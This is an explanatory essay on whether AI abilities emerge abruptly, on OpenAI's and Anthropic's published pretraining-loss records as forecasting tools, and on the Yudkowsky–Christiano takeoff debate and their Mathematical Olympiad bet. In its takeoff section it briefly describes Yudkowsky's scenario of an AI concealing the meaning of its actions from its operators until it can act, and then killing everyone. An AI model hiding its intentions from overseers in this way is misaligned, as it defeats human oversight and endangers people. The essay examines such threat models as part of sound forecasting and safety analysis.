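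This challenges both sides of the argument about emergence. Wei and colleagues take a jump to mark the scale at which an ability appears, but some smaller models may already be able to learn it. Schaeffer and colleagues expected continuous measures to smooth out many jumps, but here the models still fall into two groups. Zhao and colleagues also find one abrupt change with size. Every run fails below the minimum size, and just above it a separate group of successful runs appears at once. Researchers cannot look for a finer transition in depth, because a network cannot have between two and three layers.

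On the counting task, one-layer networks handled the lengths they were trained on almost perfectly but failed at longer ones, however wide they were. Deeper networks could succeed. So the sceptic's premise that no amount of scaling would be enough can be true when scaling only adds width, even if adding depth would work.

These results all come from small or partly retrained models. The counting and addition networks each trained within hours on a single chip, and the Qwen models kept most of what they had learned before the reset. The results do not establish how often a frontier model would gain or miss an ability if its developer trained it again.

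### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that abruptness is the wrong test. For them, emergence means that a system has reorganised in a way that allows a shorter description, one that predicts its behaviour without following every part. Fluid dynamics describes flowing water in this way without tracking its molecules. They say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

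1. *Scaling:* adding components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. *Criticality:* a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
3. *Compression:* the system uses condensed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. *Novel bases:* the system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
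5. *Generalization:* abilities gained on one task help with different tasks.

A jump in accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program may fail until its programmer adds the last missing loop and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence. They also ask for more evidence from trained systems than from water or crystals, because training adjusts every component towards the desired output. Researchers therefore cannot establish emergence from behaviour alone and have to find the new organisation inside the network.

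The modular addition network is a good candidate by this standard. Five frequencies describe what it does, and discarding nearly everything else improves its predictions. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for large language models incomplete, partly because researchers have not conclusively ruled out the possibility that the models memorised answers, or shown that simpler models lack the same abilities.

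Their definition is more useful to scientists who want to explain a network than to forecasters who want warning. A model that suddenly completes a dangerous task by piecing together memorised steps might fail all five conditions, even though it would surprise the people responsible for it.

### What changes when an ability appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the missing component. They used saved copies of models from the Pythia family, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

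Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring saved copies of the model, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the ability by inserting the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy just after the leap into the copy just before it. The earlier copy already had much of the necessary machinery and lacked only the right attention patterns. In a separate artificial task, nudging attention towards the correct pattern from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate, where previously the loss had fallen in a series of sudden drops.

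Some abilities depend less on the seed. Barez and colleagues describe work by van der Wal and colleagues (2025) in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across training runs, but a few runs differed substantially.

A smooth overall loss curve can hide many such events, because many sharp drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a network with 9 million parameters on three-digit addition and grouped the output digits by how the loss on each changed during training. This separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. When they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the network's parameters had moved, 97% of the digits in one group involved a carry.

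By their count, 36% of the groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the overall curve had flattened, compared with none before the split. But they define a breakthrough as the point where a group's curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point. The count shows that groups improved at different times, but judging how abruptly they improved requires looking at the curves.

An ability may also be present inside a model before the model can express it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) separates what a model represents from what its final stage, the readout, turns into token probabilities. In models with 31 million parameters, changing only how fast the readout learned changed when a distinction appeared in the output, yet final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other. The tests covered choices between two tokens, so they don't show that a complex skill can be hidden in the same way.

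### Forecasting the change before it happens

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and then look for its beginnings in saved copies. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe, an independent researcher, made predictions in advance for both grokking and induction in small networks. For induction, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. The ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The helper head that labels each token with its predecessor passed a fixed threshold about 975 steps earlier, and the seeds reached that threshold in almost the same order as they later gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). Overall training loss ranked the seeds equally well,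 but only about 50 steps before the ability appeared.

Howe then applied the rule unchanged to new runs. The predicted interval contained the actual time in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. But in a language where the helper head had another use, the head also formed in all 10 runs that Howe had prevented from learning induction, so the rule gave 10 false alarms. Howe eliminated them by also requiring an early sign of copying. The reliability of an internal measure thus depends on how well the researcher understands the mechanism, and nobody yet understands the mechanisms behind most abilities of large models.

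Howe's forecasts are about when an ability appears within a run. Researchers would also need many seeds at each of several closely spaced sizes to settle whether larger models differ abruptly from smaller ones. With ten seeds, an estimated success rate near 45% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from 30%; with 200 seeds, the error is below 4 points. If the success rate and the quality of successful runs both rose smoothly with size, the jumps in curves based on one run per size would come from gradually changing odds of success. If the success rate instead went from zero to nearly 100% between neighbouring sizes, there would be a threshold in model size itself.

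In the same runs, researchers would track an internal measure chosen beforehand. If the measure grew steadily before behaviour jumped, that would point to a gradual cause, provided the measure did not grow the same way in runs prevented from gaining the ability. If both jumped together, even between copies saved a few training steps apart, that would be evidence of an abrupt change in the network, though a smoother precursor might still exist. Hundreds of full runs would cost too much for frontier models, but developers could save copies more often and repeat the partial resets that Zhao and colleagues used. The resets would test how reliably a model regains an ability, but not how it first acquired it.

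## OpenAI's loss record: whether a falling loss tells which abilities come next

Howe could forecast an ability in small networks because the relevant component was already known. Nobody knows the relevant components for most abilities of large commercial models, so developers track pretraining loss, a much broader measure that they rarely publish. In November 2026 Pachocki released OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed that leading developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

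Such a limit is useful only if a model's loss is a good guide to its abilities. To forecast abilities from loss, a forecaster must predict what loss the next model will reach and, separately, what a model with that loss will be able to do.

### Thirteen models and one set of code

OpenAI tested every base model on the same sample of internal code, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Later models went below 0.8. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. The released GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November is at 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*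 (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

These numbers are easier to grasp as probabilities. A model with an average loss of L typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), which is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% at a loss of 0.76 and about 50% at 0.70. These differences multiply over a passage, so across 100 tokens of typical test code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does. A reader can't tell from these figures whether either model can prove a theorem.

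机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss to benchmarks. Loss covers a wide range of abilities in one number, and it stays informative once models solve nearly every task. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. This last claim is the most ambitious of the four and the one that matters for forecasting sudden change.

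Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss. He infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

That bend makes even the next loss hard to predict from the date. The two lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to the data meet in February 2026, and by November they were about 0.10 apart, more than the difference between the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly three years, and reaching 0.68 would take more than three and a half. The unreleased model's loss is already almost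 halfway from 0.761 to 0.70.

If developers keep the training method fixed, loss usually falls along a regular curve as they add parameters, data and computing power. They can therefore estimate a large model's loss from several small ones, which is a better way to forecast than extending a trend over time. But they can't use the curve to predict when a better method will appear or when a company will decide to spend more.

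### From a loss to a list of abilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, replied to OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on its vertical axis. Mowshowitz quotes the reply beside the data. The reply is a little unfair, since outsiders could not have made predictions about OpenAI's private test code. But anyone could have made such predictions for loss on public text, much as Wei had suggested for single benchmarks.

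The same dispute came up over GPT-3. In the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same point in another year or two, and was not very impressed. Another answered that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", a standard collection of annotated text. Both could be right, because GPT-3 might have been only a year or two ahead in predicting text and still have surprised people by picking up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

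*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) made the best early case for a link between loss and particular abilities. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved throughout training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On some tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The pattern remained with continuous metrics, so strict scoring alone does not explain it.

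Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size. In Adler's terms, loss would be the underlying quantity and 2.2 the critical threshold. But they found that threshold by looking at the models' task scores, so their method can't give one for a task that every model still fails. Their models also shared one data mixture and one tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 on their text can't be compared with a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code.

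Loss predicts performance less reliably across a wider range of tasks and experiments. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined published results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably on 18 of them (39%) as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy to show a clear trend. The paper also found that seemingly harmless changes, such as using a different text to measure loss, could change the trend.

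The two results are compatible. Du and colleagues held the training recipe nearly constant, so a lower loss meant that a model had learned more from the same material. Two models trained with different recipes can have the same loss but be good at different things, because the loss is an average over all tokens and does not show which ones a model predicts well. OpenAI's record covers four years of changing data and methods, so it is closer to this second case, which is harder for forecasters.

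### Equal losses and unequal models

Two weeks after OpenAI's release, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own loss record. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on loss because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

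Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the following values. Each company measured loss on its own code, so the losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
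| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but only 0.002 in loss. The larger difference between them is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write long chains of reasoning before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

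This is a problem for any simple threshold in loss. In Economos's formulation of a superficial difference in kind, reaching the threshold is sufficient for the new property. If the property is a score of at least 145, o3 has it and GPT-4.5 does not, even though o3 has the higher pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 would therefore have reached any loss threshold that o3 had reached. The underlying quantity, if there is a single one, must also depend on what happens after pretraining.

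Loss is still informative when the later training is similar. Across Anthropic's three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, loss fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225 as index scores rose from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's finding that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This suggests a narrower and more plausible claim, that loss tracks what a model can do immediately, while its success on long problems depends heavily on how well it uses the steps it writes.

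Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So if the best open models gained 10 points in a year, a model built on a base no better than last year's would gain about 5. The result did not depend much on whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text.

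Any list of abilities expected at a loss of 0.70 therefore needs a date, or at least a description of the later training. A model at that loss in 2028 could probably do more than one in 2027. Ivanov doubts whether the estimate applies to closed models, particularly if loss reached a limit and developers could improve models only through later training and longer reasoning. Developers would then put more effort into both, and abilities at a fixed loss might rise faster than before.

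A limit might also make loss a less reliable measure of ability. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that companies could make loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. For instance, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, without necessarily weakening the finished model. Even if loss tracked ability before the limit, it might not afterwards, because companies would have a reason to raise their loss.

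### Why the loss began to fall faster

Calling the change in 2026 sevenfold is too precise. The ratio is between about four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll. (METR is the nonprofit evaluator for which Cotra and Denain wrote their analysis.) The sevenfold figure also compares the recent rate with an unusually flat period. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

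One explanation for the bend is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. OpenAI's models now do some of the company's research, and better pretraining methods would lower the loss directly. But in the overfeed.news summary, Pachocki places the large effect in the future, saying pretraining could "conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. AI could already have helped in 2026, but his remark is not a claim that it caused the bend.

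A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary cause. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods its staff had worked out in the meantime, and then used computing power that had been available for a successful training recipe. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim to know that it happened.

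A backlog of delayed methods and spare computing power would explain both the flat stretch and the fall, while AI-assisted research would explain only the fall. If the backlog is the main cause, the loss should return to a slower decline once OpenAI has used it up, whereas if AI-assisted research is, the faster decline should continue or steepen as the assistants improve.

If AI assistance has a general effect, it ought to appear in Anthropic's record too. The figures in 机器之心 fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November is at 0.225, so the rate since April is about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's rate only about doubled, while OpenAI's rose between four and ten times, although the outlet describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026.

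Part of Anthropic's increase may come from the dates, because a company can test an internal model months before it would release one. Adding internal models only at the end of a curve therefore makes the latest improvements appear earlier and the end look steeper. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's internal model out of their fit. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before then.

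The weaker bend in Anthropic's losses is consistent with a cause specific to OpenAI, such as the end of a long delay. This evidence is not decisive, because Anthropic may have applied AI assistance more to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, and its losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's.

Some of the bend in OpenAI's loss curve could come from the test itself. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve's shape. The small sample is not a serious problem on its own, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually hard sample would raise all their losses. Its narrowness is more of a concern. Raschka expects some future gains to come from routine work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mixture. If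 OpenAI has already increased that share, its models' loss will have fallen more on code than on other text. OpenAI could show whether this happened by publishing the same curve for several kinds of text.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the chart. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If the newer tokenizer cuts a file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the file as well as GPT-4 did would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for this, and if the new tokens are longer on its code, the chart understates the progress made by 2024. The change came too early to create the drop in 2026, but it could make the earlier stretch look flatter and so inflate the ratio between the two rates. Reporting loss per character would remove the problem.

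The chart also leaves out how much computing power went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI simply resumed scaling. If they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods or better data, whether people or AI made the discoveries.

Anthropic's figures suggest that methods matter a great deal. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan adds that better algorithms have contributed so much that a model's loss now reflects its abilities far better than its total training compute does. Sceptics may therefore be right that more computing power alone would not have produced these models, but it would not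 follow that progress must be slow. Researchers also use computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### A break in the loss but not in the scores

According to Techkoll, METR finds no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own METR Capability Index to match the sharp bend in loss. If a lower loss brings greater ability, these combined capability scores should show such a break.

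METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason in a research note of 5 December 2026, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models differ in two ways: how well the base model predicts text, and how effectively the finished model uses a long series of output tokens. A model can get better at checking its work or trying another approach while its base model's loss hardly changes. Models can use output tokens flexibly on the two indices, so both kinds of progress raise their scores. They add that the balance between the two kinds of progress has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

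This could hide the bend. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2024 and 2025, better use of output tokens contributes 13 of those points each year and lower loss contributes 2. In 2026, the first contributes 5 and the second 10. The index stays on a straight line even though the contribution from lower loss is five times as large as before.

The hypothesis still has to explain why gains from output tokens would slow at about the time loss starts falling faster, as they must for the total to stay on its line. OpenAI could have moved people and computing power from output tokens to lowering loss, but the timing could also be a coincidence, and the hypothesis is easier to fit to the record when nobody has measured the gains from output tokens separately. Alternatively, the index may be too coarse to show the change, because its units, like those of most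 ability measures, depend partly on the statistical model behind it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's slope on the Epoch index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Yet OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Anthropic's slope didn't double until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. METR's assessment of Anthropic has encouraged others to credit AI assistance instead.

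The cause of the 2024 change is also uncertain, because Epoch AI notes that developers changed several things at once. Still, the scores broke from their trend while the loss stayed on its own, and the reverse happened later, so someone tracking only one of them would have missed a change in the other.

If METR's explanation is right, scores should have started rising faster in 2026, when the loss began falling faster, but only on tasks that models must answer without writing out any reasoning, not on tasks that allow long reasoning. Evaluators could test this by giving OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra the same questions under both conditions. If scores didn't speed up under either, the faster fall in loss might have come from something of little practical use, such as familiarity with OpenAI's style of code.

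### A forecast that could fail

Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction made in advance, unlike most claims about loss. But "transformative" could describe many different outcomes, and some impressive new ability is likely to appear within a year whether or not loss is the reason. The link between 0.76 and mathematics is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI published it after the results. The model that produced those results had presumably also gone through a good deal of reinforcement learning, so its base loss can't fully explain them.

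In a proper test, OpenAI or Anthropic would publish a list of tasks before training its next large model. For each task, the company would give the loss at which it expects success, a range for the score and the scoring rule. It would also state which text and tokenizer it uses to measure the loss, how much reinforcement learning the model will receive and how many tokens the model may use per task. o3 and GPT-4.5 show how much the last two can matter. The list should include tasks that the company expects the model to fail, because otherwise a forecaster could succeed by predicting that everything will improve.

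The next step would be to compare the list with a simpler forecast that ignores loss and extends each benchmark's past trend to the release date. If the two were equally accurate, loss would still track progress but wouldn't help predict which abilities come next. If the list were clearly more accurate, both for this model and for the following one, Yudkowsky's objection would no longer hold for the abilities on it.

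To check for abilities that nobody had thought to list, outside evaluators could also try the finished model on a broad set of new tasks and count the successes the company had not anticipated. According to 机器之心, both companies have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees', so this check could happen before a public release. At OpenAI's recent rate, a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range could exist by the middle of 2027, which leaves only a few months to list the expected abilities.

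## The Yudkowsky–Christiano debate and the Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's complaint about OpenAI's loss chart continues an argument he had in 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. They disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Christiano expects weaker versions of very powerful AI to transform the economy first. Yudkowsky expects those versions to change rather little until someone builds a system that combines the pieces they lacked. The two looked for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed and settled on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025.

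### Christiano: the weaker version comes first

Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that AI would affect growth and military power almost as much.

Christiano turned this into a testable claim that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Under this claim, annual growth would rise from about 3% to an average of 19% for four years before reaching 100%.

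Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with the alternative. Suppose the growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Output would more than double over the four years ending with the 48%, so the takeoff would count as slow, even though growth went from ordinary to a near-doubling in one year within only five years. AI Impacts presents Christiano's definition alongside that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

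The second premise, that a bit less intelligence means only a bit less effect, is the one about degree. Christiano defends it by arguing that developers want useful systems, so they would probably have already made any easy change that made an AI far more useful. This argument applies to well-funded fields with many competitors and could fail in a neglected one. It doesn't depend on any general rule that differences of degree stay differences of degree.

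### Yudkowsky: most of the ideas, little of the effect

Yudkowsky grants the first premise and rejects the second. He writes that one can always find something in a process that is "continuous on some level", but it may have no bearing on the outcome. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% more slowly. He knows of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

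Yudkowsky also thinks that thresholds in the world can make a small difference in ability matter a great deal. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that is certain it can hide everything can act. A large difference in ability can also matter very little. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save almost no time, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. For these reasons, he expects world output to stay near its trend until AI abruptly kills everyone. He also thinks an AI able to improve itself could cross several thresholds in quick succession.

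In Adler's terms, most of these are superficial differences in kind, because the cause varies by degree and the effect appears at a threshold. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on two factual premises, that partly capable systems have little effect and that developers will pass through that stage before the world can respond. It doesn't require a general rule that anything new in kind arrives in a jump. His main evidence for the first premise is that a modest genetic change separates humans from chimpanzees. He concedes that the training methods behind GPT-3 follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did, which weakens the analogy for language models. He chose his other examples because the precursors achieved so little, which means the examples can't establish how often that happens.

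He also holds that progress looks smooth only to people who already know which quantity to plot. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Afterwards, researchers identify the right quantity and find that its growth rate never changed.

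Christiano could make almost any history look smooth if he were free to choose the quantity after the event, and no smooth curve would count against Yudkowsky if he could dismiss each one as the wrong quantity. Christiano offered to forecast revenue or any existing benchmark. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew where on such trends the milestones he cared about would fall, which is largely why they found it so hard to agree on a bet.

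### Fast without a jump

A takeoff can be continuous and still too fast to handle. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, since no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that doesn't require a jump in progress. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

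A jump can also be small. By one estimate, GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of trend in predicting text, with no visible effect on world output. Whether a takeoff is dangerous depends on how long the intermediate systems last and what people can do with them in that time. Yudkowsky allows that an AI able to hide 95% of its intentions will precede one able to hide everything, "albeit perhaps only 2 hours earlier". That process is continuous, but two hours is too short for the warning to be useful. Four years of 19% growth would give governments a warning they could act on.

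### The terms of the bet

Most of the disagreement was about events too far in the future to check. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw no good way to pay Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky was right, since the proof would come just before the world ended.

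At the Olympiad, held on set dates each year, the best high-school mathematicians in the world get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and the cutoff for gold changes from year to year. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked the sixth problem. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

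Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano based his estimate on a trend. Christiano first thought a win by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within the week after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. He expected that if AI won, it would probably be with a specialised theorem prover in a year with a low cutoff and several problems that suited machines.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained the terms on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems and keep to the contestants' time limit. Only complete solutions counted, but the AI could write them in ordinary mathematical prose or in a formal language. A company could not run a hundred systems and report the best result, though one system could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches.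 He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. When some traders wanted to count a new model's score on the 2024 problems, he ruled that only the 2025 contest mattered by then.

### Gold in July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the cutoff for gold. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reproduces the company's statement that the model had no tools or internet access and that three former medallists graded each proof. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and neither model solved the sixth problem. Only Google had officially entered, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported, and the IMO certified its result.

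People disputed whether this met the terms. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a team's reported success can depend heavily on how much time it gets, whether its members work together and whether it submits only its best attempts. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Tao and accepts his objection, but says it matters mainly for comparing one AI with another. Official graders marked Google's entry, which resolves the doubt about marking, but Google did not reveal how much computing power it used. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints, which Christiano's terms did not rule out.

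Mowshowitz raised a different doubt, pointing out that much of Christiano's scepticism had concerned the hardest problem, and that Christiano was right about it. But the bet was about gold, and Yudkowsky won it. According to a later comment under Christiano's original post, the market resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

The way AI won fits Christiano's general picture better than his forecast did. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof had solved four problems, worth 28 points, although it took longer than the rules allow. Gold required one more problem, and a medal cutoff turns that step into a change of category, much as strict scoring does for arithmetic. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated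 40 the year before, and in May another Google model had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the problem rated 25 when evaluators gave it four tries and had it choose among many drafts each time. It came close on two others. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed greater reliability rather than a new ability, since each model had a single submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs. Two companies reached the same score at the same contest with somewhat different methods, and a weaker public system was not far behind. These results would be a strange coincidence if one missing ingredient had separated success from failure. But Epoch AI's point limits this evidence too, because five fairly easy problems and one extremely hard one could not have revealed much about the abilities in between.

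### How far one result should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Write Y for Yudkowsky's view and C for Christiano's, and suppose for the moment that one of them is right and that each implies its author's forecast. Then

odds of Y to C after the result = odds before × P(result | Y) / P(result | C).

For a gold medal the last factor is 0.16/0.08 = 2. For no gold medal it would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91.

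| Probability of Y beforehand | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 46% | 28% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |

Someone who doubted Yudkowsky at the start should still doubt him, but less. Christiano expressed the same result in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if it did not. Yudkowsky would need seven independent wins of this size to move even odds past 100 to 1 in his favor. Christiano would have needed about eight failures by AI to gain as much as Yudkowsky did from one success.

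Even a factor of 2 is probably too large an update toward Yudkowsky, because the two forecasts did not follow from the two theories. Christiano noted in advance that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, that the field had almost no trend to extrapolate, and that companies had invested little in it. The bet therefore did not test whether progress is continuous where many people compete. One commenter suggested a factor nearer 1.05, which would raise a probability of 50% to only about 51%. Christiano largely agreed that readers should not simply double Yudkowsky's weight.

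Yet he had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. He would take it as a sign that the pace of progress depends more on engineering effort than on gradual scaling, so that an ability could arrive quickly once people worked on it. He said he would update somewhat less if AI won without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

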